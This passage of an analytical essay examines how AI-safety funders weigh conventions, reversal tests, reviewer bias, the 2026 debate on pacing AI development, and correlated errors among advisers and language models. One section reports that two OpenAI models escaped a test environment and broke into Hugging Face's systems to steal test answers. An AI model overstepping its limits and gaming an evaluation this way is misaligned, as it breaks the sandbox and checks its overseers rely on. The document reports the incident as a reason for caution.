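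A better criterion is whether the people who hold a convention would have found out if it was wrong. Karnofsky's comparison with financial markets is weak on this point. A trader who correctly thinks a share is overpriced can profit by betting against it, but someone who correctly thinks AI development is too fast has no comparable way to slow it, because its pace depends mostly on money, chips and competition. Companies would quickly learn if they were moving too slowly, because customers would leave, but they might not learn that they were moving too fast until there was a disaster.

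The public's view hasn't been shaped by much feedback either, and most people know little about how AI works. Their view is useful mainly because they don't share the companies' commercial interest in speed. None of the three conventions deserves the respect we would give a village remedy, because none has been tested by generations of families. Regression to normality won't necessarily favour caution here, because a foundation that treats the industry's behaviour as normal will demand extraordinary evidence for slowing down and very little for carrying on.

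### Reversing the question

Bostrom and Ord devised a way to check whether someone prefers the present state merely because it is present. If a person thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they have to explain why it is already at its best value. That would be a surprising coincidence, because most quantities could take many values and only a few can be best. Someone who has no explanation is probably suffering from status quo bias.

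Their example was human intelligence. Many people think a safe way of making everyone cleverer would do more harm than good, but hardly any of them would welcome a safe way of making everyone slightly less clever.

The same test applies to the pace of AI development. Suppose an adviser thinks slowing progress by a fifth would be bad. If the adviser would welcome speeding it up by a fifth, the view passes the test, and the argument turns to the merits of speed. If the adviser thinks both changes would be bad, it is fair to ask why today's pace would be ideal, since nobody chose it for the good of humanity.

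Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to answer such a challenge, and some of them work better for AI than for intelligence:

- **Selection.** A heart is probably the right size for its body because evolution would have removed worse sizes. Competition selects among AI companies too, but for revenue and capability, and a pace that suits those aims need not suit everyone else.
- **The cost of switching.** The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. Slowing AI would require inspectors, treaties and new laws. Bostrom and Ord thought such costs seldom decisive for intelligence, because a society pays once and benefits permanently. A slowdown of a year or two has much less time to repay its costs.
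- **Risk.** A change can be a bad bet even if the present state is unlikely to be the best. This works only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, so the adviser has to compare the dangers of slowing down with the dangers of carrying on.
- **The interests of people already alive.** Some of them will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured in time. This is a serious reason against slowing down, but it is also a reason to speed up.

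The test has further limits. It assumes a single quantity that can go up or down, but the pace of AI is many quantities, including each company's own pace. Someone can consistently oppose the most careful company slowing down alone, because a less careful one may then end up in control of the world, and still support all companies slowing down together. Bostrom and Ord also warned that the test is less informative about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. It is therefore a stronger challenge to an adviser who rejects a modest slowdown than to one who rejects a complete halt.

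The status quo is also ambiguous. Bostrom and Ord distinguish the present level of a quantity from whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. For AI the two now differ, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Development could go much faster if nobody intervenes, so keeping this year's pace could require new restrictions.

Their second test, the double reversal test, uses that difference. Suppose AI would double the pace of research from 1 to 2, and governments respond with a rule that halves it, which keeps it at 1. Later AI's contribution ends while the rule is still in force, so the pace falls to 0.5. Someone who would then keep the rule thinks 0.5 is better than 1, and so has a reason to favour the rule even if AI had never sped up research. Someone who would repeal it thinks 1 is better than both 0.5 and 2. That view may be right, but anyone who holds it still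 has to give the explanation that the simpler test requires.

### Ten reasons and one motive

People seldom say they prefer something because it is familiar. They give other reasons, and cluster thinking lets them give many. Toner and Beckstead both worried that a long list of reasons can hide rationalisation.

Until Karnofsky can tell whether someone is rationalising, he gives that person's view intermediate weight. He also wishes that people who favour explicit models were slower to dismiss someone who has a good record but gives one weak reason. A cluster thinker may base a judgement on many half-remembered observations and be able to name only one. He adds that explicit models can hide rationalisation too, since they often contain guesses that can be adjusted to produce any answer. Their advantage is that critics can see the guesses.

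Beckstead's remedy was to re-examine the other arguments whenever one of them is badly weakened. A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a colleague offers ten reasons for renewing the familiar programme. Each has a 90% chance of being sound if she is reasoning honestly, and a 30% chance if she is rationalising. The two possibilities are equally likely, so on average six of the ten reasons are sound. The foundation checks one at random and finds that it is wrong. The chance that she is rationalising rises to about 88%, and the expected number of sound reasons among the other nine falls from 5.4 to 3.4. Losing one argument should therefore reduce the support for her position by far more than a tenth.

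In the same comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt said that it makes sense to re-examine models when they disagree, but that their agreement doesn't deserve much confidence if someone had to keep adjusting them to get it.

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis describes a pattern that can reveal the problem, in which someone claims that the best option for one goal is also the best for another. Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares about human welfare, he concludes that the opera is best for that too. Such coincidences are rare even when two goals generally go together. Fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, but the fastest runner in the world is not the best thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Even without such a trade-off, many candidates are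 nearly the best for the first goal, and usually one of them happens to do better on the second than the top candidate does.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best option for the arts is also the best for welfare. An honest expert claims this only when it is true, while a biased one always claims it. If one expert in five is biased, about 71% of the experts who make the claim are biased, but hearing it still raises the chance that it is true from 10% to 36%. This fits Lewis's advice to keep talking to people like Oliver, since bias does not make a person wrong and anyone accused of bias can easily make the same accusation in return.

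Convergence is less surprising if there are only a few options or if the two goals are closely linked. Weaker claims are also less suspicious. Lewis thought it plausible that a vegan diet is good for animals and better than most diets for health and the environment, but not that it is best for all three and also the tastiest.

People should be suspicious of their own reasoning when a new belief changes nothing about what they do. For example, someone becomes convinced that the far future matters enormously, then concludes that the career they already had is the best way to help it. Lewis admitted he had argued this way about global poverty, and suspected that his decision to stay in medicine was not really based on the merits. Similarly, if a foundation's staff come to believe that AI might escape human control within a few years, and their old grants still look like the best response, they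 should find out whether anyone has compared those grants with the alternatives since they changed their minds.

### How panels score new ideas

The claim that groups of evaluators undervalue strange ideas has so far rested on examples, but economists and management researchers have also tested it with real money and proposals, mostly in medicine.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a leading medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, giving 2,130 scores. The team measured novelty by how far a proposal combined medical subject terms that had not appeared together in earlier research. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also marked down proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

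Random assignment makes the result about closeness to the evaluator's field convincing, since the same proposal went to people both near to it and far from it. The result about novelty is harder to interpret because the experiment recorded scores, not how the research later turned out. The researchers considered their findings consistent with the limits of people's ability to judge new ideas. But if highly novel proposals fail more often, as a defender of regression to normality would expect, their lower scores may be correct.

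*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) describes two field experiments on how evaluators respond to each other's opinions. The 369 evaluators, from seven universities, assessed 97 projects, with more than $250,000 in awards at stake. After giving a score, each evaluator saw scores attributed to other reviewers, which the experimenters had varied, and could revise their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also wrote more about the project's weaknesses.

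Comparing notes can favour projects that nobody dislikes if enthusiasts lower their scores more than sceptics raise theirs. In an invented example, one project gets 6 out of 10 from both reviewers, while another gets 9 and 4 and leads with an average of 6.5. After the reviewers compare notes, the enthusiast lowers their score for the second project by 3 points and the sceptic raises theirs by 1. The project's average falls to 5.5, and it loses. New ideas will often suffer in this way if they divide opinion more than familiar ones do, even when no reviewer mentions novelty.

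By contrast, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that journals accepted novel work more often. It examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in each manuscript's references. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional also did better, so the journals seemed to favour new ideas in a familiar setting. The study was not an experiment, and an editor choosing finished papers faces less risk than a funder choosing plans, but it is a good reason not to assume that experts punish novelty everywhere.

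These results only partly apply to AI grants. A medical reviewer mostly asks whether a project will work, whereas the foundation's hardest question is whether success would do harm. An unusual combination of keywords is also a poor measure of the kind of strangeness that worries a cluster thinker. A small AI funder may have no panel, which removes the effect of shared scores, but it may also know its applicants personally, which probably strengthens the wish to please friends.

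The effect that Lane and colleagues found could even help guard against hidden harms. If Dai sat on the panel for the bioweapons grant and gave it a very low score, other reviewers might lower theirs by more than his cap would allow. Reviewers who pay more attention to weaknesses after a critic speaks help prevent bad grants if the critic has noticed a real problem. The same tendency would hurt the verification project if one reviewer found it embarrassing. The foundation could reduce that risk by collecting every reviewer's score and written reasons before sharing any of them with the panel.

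### The idea of slowing down

Proposals to slow AI are a useful test of the charge that weighing many perspectives lets conventional opinion override good arguments, because informed opinion about these proposals changed a great deal in four years. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, described the earlier attitude in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Her impression was that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it down, although many agreed that nobody should speed it up.

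The reversal test is designed to detect that combination. People who think it bad to go faster and won't consider going slower need to explain why the present speed is right. Most of them probably had a different kind of explanation. They may have thought a slower pace would be better but believed that nobody could achieve it, because other companies or countries would carry on, or that trying would antagonise AI researchers whose cooperation they needed.

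Those explanations mix the three routes to a conventional choice. The claim that rivals would carry on is empirical and could be correct. The worry about antagonising researchers is partly about consequences and partly about approval, and outsiders can't easily tell which part was larger. Grace argued that people also assumed too readily that valuable technologies always go ahead. Scientists once agreed to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and countries have held back from human cloning without much coordination. Her account draws on conversations, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many people held each view.

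In March 2023, a public letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

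The mood changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said that OpenAI had paused its own training in response, and that AI development might need pacing to give society time to adapt.

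A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories told her that they wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

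In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress had become drastically faster. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable because researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and then with authoritarian ones.

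Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also promised an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that he suggested the delay could grow over time.

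Some people consider this far too little. Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the 14-day promise made the proposed speed look more like 85, and he thinks the driver should stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

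Others still oppose slowing down or distrust the people proposing it. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Chinese critics had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Experts have also questioned whether a slowdown makes sense. Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

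Amodei himself may make the best argument against a slowdown when he describes AI's benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. Suppose a two-year delay leads to 10 million deaths a year, or 20 million in total. Among 8 billion people, that is as bad as raising everyone's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. On those figures, a slowdown would be well worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by one point. But if it gave the lead to a more reckless developer and raised the risk by a point, that danger would come on top of the deaths from the delay. So the disagreement is less about how much cures matter than about whether slowing down reduces the danger.

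### Convention or evidence

Many more people now favour some kind of slowdown. This is consistent with convention having kept people from considering a good option for years, but also with people having changed their minds at the right time because the evidence had changed.

Amodei's stated reasons support the second reading. If he rejected a pause in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to study, better models remove that objection. Someone who had never cared about convention or approval could have made the same change at the same time. The two new facts he cites also concern how dangerous AI is rather than how respectable it is to worry about it.

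The reasons Grace's contemporaries had for dismissing a slowdown fit this reading less well. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor AI's growing part in research makes rival companies or countries more willing to cooperate, and the July statement mentions the pressure on each not to slow down alone. If people once dropped the idea because they thought coordination was hopeless, and took it up again while coordination was still very hard, something other than the evidence on coordination changed. They may have decided that the danger was now great enough to justify trying something unlikely to work, and they may also have noticed that their employers would no longer mind.

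Amodei's argument about 2023 also concerns only when to slow down, not when to prepare for it. The July signatories complained that the world lacks the tools to control the pace. Suppose such tools take three years to develop, cost 5 units, and would be worth 100 if a slowdown became necessary. Someone who thought in 2023 that there was a 30% chance of needing them by 2026 should have valued the work at a net 25 units (30% of 100, minus 5), even if they agreed that an immediate pause was pointless. This calculation leaves out the harm the tools might do by concentrating power, which could make the net value negative if it were large enough. But the objection to pausing was not a reason to reject research on how to pause. If funders rejected that research because a pause sounded extreme, they put convention ahead of a good argument.

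The signatures are also ambiguous evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Almost a quarter supported the statement without public credit, which suggests conviction, but also suggests that some of them still saw a risk in being named, although several senior executives had signed. The opposite worry applies to those who signed openly, because an employee's agreement with a position is weaker evidence once the company's chief executive has endorsed it, just as an adviser's approval is weaker evidence when a project is familiar.

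Support from outside the industry is a little more informative because it comes from people with different interests. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they were already committed to regulating AI, and they were reacting to the same incidents as everyone else.

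Lewis's warning applies to Amodei as well. Amodei writes that his strategy of setting an example for other companies works better if Anthropic is in the lead, and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Anthropic's investors also want it to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader may gain from a rule that holds everyone in position. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since being ahead also speeds up the field, and says that the company has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. None of this makes the case for pacing wrong.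 People who called for a pause years ago have prior commitments too, and should also be suspicious if every new event seems to confirm what they already thought.

A cluster thinker who only counted respectable opinions would have opposed an AI slowdown in 2022 and might support a mild one now, but the count would not show in either year whether slowing down does good. It would help if people said in advance what would change their minds. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that promise is hard to check unless the company also says which test results or incidents would convince it.

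## What agreement is worth when perspectives share a source

If many of the first 1,134 signatories of the July 2026 statement on pacing AI were reacting to the same incident and had read the same essays, the list represents far fewer than 1,134 independent judgements. A cluster thinker faces this problem in every decision, because weighing several perspectives corrects mistakes only to the extent that the perspectives are wrong in different ways.

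### The effective number of perspectives

Suppose twenty advisers estimate how much good a grant will do. Part of each adviser's error is individual, such as a slip in arithmetic. The rest may be shared, because the advisers trained in the same place or relied on the same report. Averaging the estimates reduces the individual errors, since some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

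The correlation between two advisers' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always make the same one. If *n* errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of perspectives, meaning the number of independent perspectives that would be as informative as the correlated ones at hand:

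*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of twenty advisers | Typical error of their average | Most that any number of advisers can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.2 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 2 |

The last column shows 1/*r*, the limit of the effective number as more advisers join. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand advisers are worth less than two independent ones. Lowering the correlation among the original twenty to 0.3 would make them worth about three independent advisers.

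*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula compares the variances of raw averages correctly only if everyone's errors are equally variable. If one adviser is much better than the rest, the foundation may do best to listen to that adviser instead of using the average.

Yes-or-no verdicts behave similarly. Nine independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth on half of all questions, the panel is right only 60% of the time on those questions, and its overall accuracy falls to 67%.

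A shared blind spot can do more damage than copying. If all nine judges learned the same mistaken theory, each may be right only 40% of the time on the questions it covers, and their majority is then right 27% of the time. This can happen even if the judges never spoke to each other, so an investigator who checked only for copying would find nothing wrong.

Copying also weakens the majority vote as a defence against the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example with five independent actors, a majority let a harmful act through 0.9% of the time. If the other four all copy the fifth actor's judgement half the time, the figure rises to 5.4%.

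### Agreement because of the truth

The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, but their verdicts can also agree because they are right. Two doctors may both diagnose a broken leg because the leg is broken, and it would be silly to discount the second diagnosis for matching the first. Teachers who suspect copying in an exam look at the wrong answers, since two pupils who know the subject will give many of the same right answers but seldom make twenty identical mistakes.

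A foundation usually can't use the teacher's method, because nobody marks its grants. It can still ask whether its advisers would have agreed even if the grant were harmful. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the grant is harmless.

Unanimity can be especially misleading. If the nine judges, each right 60% of the time, are independent and all agree, they have a 97.5% chance of being right, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand. If they all copy one judge on half the questions, a unanimous verdict has only about a 60% chance of being right, hardly better than a single judge. Independent judges of this quality are unanimous on only 1% of questions, so almost every unanimous verdict comes from copying. In this model a six-to-three majority is more reliable, with a 77% chance of being right, because a split shows that the judges did not copy.

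Real panels are rarely so extreme, and a unanimous panel usually deserves more trust than a divided one. The example shows only that the value of unanimity depends on how people came to agree.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can overcount evidence without copying anyone outright. Suppose a report raises the probability of some claim from 50% to 75%. Alice reads it and says 75%. Bob reads the same report, treats Alice's opinion as further evidence, and arrives at 90%. Carol also reads the report, counts Alice's and Bob's opinions as independent evidence, and arrives at 99%. A survey of the three would find a growing consensus, although all their evidence comes from one report.

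Formal models can repeat each other in the same way. In the comments on GiveWell's blog, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined an analyst with two models of the same quantity, A and B. The analyst then notices a slight variation on A, called A′, and isn't sure which version is better. With the geometric mean that Karnofsky's supplement used, adding A′ could change the answer a lot even though the analyst had learned almost nothing. For example, if A gives 100 and B gives 1, the geometric mean is 10. Adding an A′ that also gives 100 raises it to about 22.

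Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing the credence in A between its two versions or, better still, keeping track of how independent the models are. Karnofsky agreed with the second suggestion. He conceded that his simplified model wrongly treated the models as independent, and so overstated how much robustness each extra one adds. Beyond the supplement's arithmetic, too, a conclusion can look robust because several models support it when those models are slight variations of one.

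Overcounting makes a cluster thinker too confident in perspectives that share a source, and it lets those perspectives outweigh independent ones. Suppose a grant is worth +2 on each of four perspectives and −3 on a fifth, and all five are equally reliable. The simple average is +1, so the foundation makes the grant. But if the first four have errors correlated at 0.8 and the fifth is independent, the four are worth only about 1.2 independent perspectives, and the best weighted average is −0.3.

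Giving each perspective its own cap makes this worse. A speculative argument with a cap of 2 can contribute 6 if its supporters present three versions of it as separate perspectives. Opponents of a grant can do the same with their arguments. A hundred people who repeat Wei Dai's argument about legible safety problems add very little to Dai's own statement of it, unless they have checked its steps.

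The four perspectives that favour the bioweapons grant could easily share a source. The experts who recommend it may also have supplied the figures for the cost estimate and judged the earlier grants successful. Common sense seems more independent, but it may share the experts' main omission, which is how the research affects when companies deploy their models.

Karnofsky's account of how he came to take aid to poor countries more seriously shows how hard it can be to count independent perspectives. In the GiveWell essay he listed several findings that had strengthened the basic argument: people he respected mostly agreed with it, the charities' work had better evidence behind it, sceptical estimates of the cost per life saved were still impressive, and aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox. The eradication of smallpox and a cost estimate for a present-day charity are largely separate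 evidence, but the agreement of people he respected might not be if the same estimates had persuaded them.

The perspectives a cluster thinker weighs are also all held in one person's mind. Michael Miller, another commenter, objected that such a person weighs only their own beliefs about other perspectives, which may be wrong. Karnofsky replied that he had meant different mental models, such as historical patterns and expected-value calculations, rather than models of what other people think. That answers the objection as Miller put it, but one person still chooses the patterns, guesses the numbers and decides which experts to believe. If that person badly wants a grant to succeed, their optimism can affect every perspective at once.

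### How a shared cue takes over

Larger groups can make worse decisions than smaller ones when their members rely partly on the same information. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) mathematically modelled animals choosing between two options, such as two feeding places. Each animal follows either its own observation or a cue that gives every animal the same information, such as a landmark they can all see. The group then goes where the majority prefers.

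Suppose each animal has a 75% chance of relying on its own observation, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise follows the landmark, which is right 55% of the time. In a very large group, 45% of the animals are right on their own, 30% are wrong on their own, and 25% follow the landmark. So 70% of the group vote correctly when the landmark is right, but only 45% do when it is wrong. The majority therefore always votes the way the landmark indicates, although only a quarter of the animals follow it.

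| Group size | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 21 | 68% |
| 101 | 62% |
| 1,001 | 55% |

A group of about twenty does best here. It is large enough to average out many individual mistakes, but small enough that, by chance, unusually many members sometimes observe correctly and can outvote those misled by a landmark. This almost never happens in a group of a thousand, which ends up less accurate than a single animal.

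Kao and Couzin find that, in general, a group's accuracy keeps improving with size only if more than half its members both rely on independent information and get it right. Averaged over all the settings in their first model, this happens 31% of the time. In a second model, a disturbance such as turbulent water makes everyone's observations better or worse together, and large groups become reliable in a third of the settings. When both kinds of correlation are present, the share falls below 8%. These percentages weight every combination of settings equally, so they don't estimate how often large groups fail in nature. The results also come from theory rather than from experiments on animals.

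The models also leave out much that people can do. Committee members, for example, can ask each other where they got their information, which Kao and Couzin's animals can't. Still, the arithmetic suggests that even a few people sharing a source can do harm. If a quarter of a foundation's advisers take their view from one prominent researcher and the rest are divided, that researcher's view may decide the outcome even if the foundation never consults the researcher.

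A later study, *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, considers groups that split into smaller units before reaching a collective decision. Splitting loses information and makes the group behave as if it were smaller, which can be an advantage when members share a cue.

### Doubling everything

Karnofsky has used averaging to defend AI safety work as a whole. He told 80,000 Hours that the odds of one person's project doing good were worse than 51 to 49. Robert Wiblin then asked him to imagine twice as many people working on every kind of project, including AI control, interpretability and governance. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because a larger sample has less noise. He imagined each person having slightly more than a 50% chance of doing good, with "some anticorrelation and some lack of correlation" between them.

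How much it helps to have many projects depends on how correlated their results are. Suppose every project does either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and each has a 51% chance of doing good. If the projects are independent, 101 of them have about a 58% chance of doing more good than harm in total. The chance is 74% with 1,001 projects and 98% with 10,001. But if their results have a correlation of 0.01, the chance never rises much above 58%, no matter how many projects there are. With a correlation of 0.1, it stays below 53%.

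Even a very small correlation therefore removes most of the benefit. One plausible cause is that safety research generally brings deployment forward, as Dai argues work on legible problems does. Progress on control and progress on oversight could then both do harm, and doubling all of the research would double that harm.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Some governance projects centralise control over AI and others spread it widely. If one kind turns out to be harmful, the other may be helpful, so funding both makes a large overall mistake less likely.

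Wiblin's thought experiment has another advantage that doesn't depend on averaging. If every approach doubles in size, none has to lose people to another. This removes one source of harm, but only for someone who can expand the whole field. A foundation that funds one more interpretability team may still pull researchers away from other work, and Karnofsky warned that even trying to double everything could be counterproductive.

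The correlation between projects affects the chance that the total is negative but not the average result, because each project in the example is worth +0.02 units in expectation whether or not its success depends on the others. Someone who only maximises expected value would therefore fund the 101 projects at any of these correlations. Knowing how independent the projects are is necessary for someone who particularly wants to avoid leaving the world worse off.

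### How independent is the AI safety field?

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive may share errors, because many people have an opinion on the question but few have time to build their own forecast. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that everyone was treating everyone else's forecast as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people. If a hundred people each repeat one of ten forecasters, in equal numbers, the hundred forecasts are worth at most ten independent ones. If the ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the hundred are worth fewer than three.

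The figure of ten in the post was a guess, not a measurement of how much people copied. The post came with a survey of whom readers deferred to. Such answers can reveal common sources, but not how often those sources are wrong.

One commenter thought people often defer without noticing. Someone who hears a technical argument that AI is a certain number of years away may accept it mainly because they trust the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. If they believe the argument itself persuaded them, they would sincerely report having formed an independent view.

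Another commenter recalled hearing more than a dozen people say in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said they had heard it from clever people they trusted. The commenter spoke to some of those people and traced the belief back to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. People who share a source can all be right, but a listener who already knew Hassabis's view should have learned almost nothing from hearing the others repeat it.

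People in AI safety share many influences and sources of funding, which gives them plenty of opportunities to share mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many leading researchers credit the early writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of new researchers' training. Staff move between funders, AI companies and the organisations that test those companies' models, and many of them are also friends or partners. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article partly criticises its publisher's own circle.

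Transformer reports several complaints about the results. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvented existing methods. A group of scientists compared research on scheming AI to studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which researchers had read too much into the animals' behaviour. They also worried about groupthink, pointing out that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers on scheming.

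David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Talking only to colleagues makes it easier to exchange ideas quickly, but less likely that someone with a different background will notice a mistake.

Interviews from the same period suggest that the field is less uniform than its social ties imply. *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises conversations with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought campaigning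 for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. The experts also named very different mistakes by the field.

These counts are hard to interpret because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with every person. The interviewer also looked for people with diverse opinions and backgrounds, though nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Most importantly, the interviewer asked people to set aside others' opinions and answer from their own understanding. That is a good way to find out what experts would think independently, but when a foundation asks for advice, experts answer after hearing what their colleagues think.

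Some of the interviewees worried about independence. Eight said that the field was too insular, and four said that its members didn't think for themselves enough. Daniel Filan gave an example of how a field's expectations can follow its latest success. When DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo. Once language models became exciting, people expected it to look like a language model. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the second expectation may have been much better than the first. But in both cases many forecasts relied on one conspicuous piece of evidence, as the animals relied on one landmark.

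People who openly disagree about some questions may not have formed their views on others independently. Everybody in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which is partly why they worked in the field. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random. It would be stronger evidence if many of them had begun as sceptics and changed their minds after studying the subject.

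The foundation worries mainly that its grant might do harm, and insiders at least discuss that possibility. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, told the interviewer that the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". If views like his are common among the foundation's advisers, their support for a grant is less likely to mean that they all failed to consider harm.

Neither Transformer nor the FAR.AI interviews measured how often people in the field make the same errors. To do that, a researcher would need many predictions from the same people, recorded before they compared notes, on questions that now have known answers. Shared funders and friendships give reason to suspect that their errors are highly correlated, though their disagreements suggest the correlation is probably not close to 1. Without a number to put into the formula, a foundation can't tell whether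 twenty favourable experts provide as much evidence as two independent ones or as much as seven.

### When advisers ask the same models

Experts with different employers and friends can still come to share a source by asking AI models for help. Language models are useful for studying shared error because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions and compare their wrong answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from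 different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults only the best models may therefore get less variety than someone who includes weaker ones.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, in which case the models agreed for a good reason. But if the models all misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying elsewhere helps little. The same could happen to a research team if several foundations use AI to screen proposals.

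In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above 2.6.

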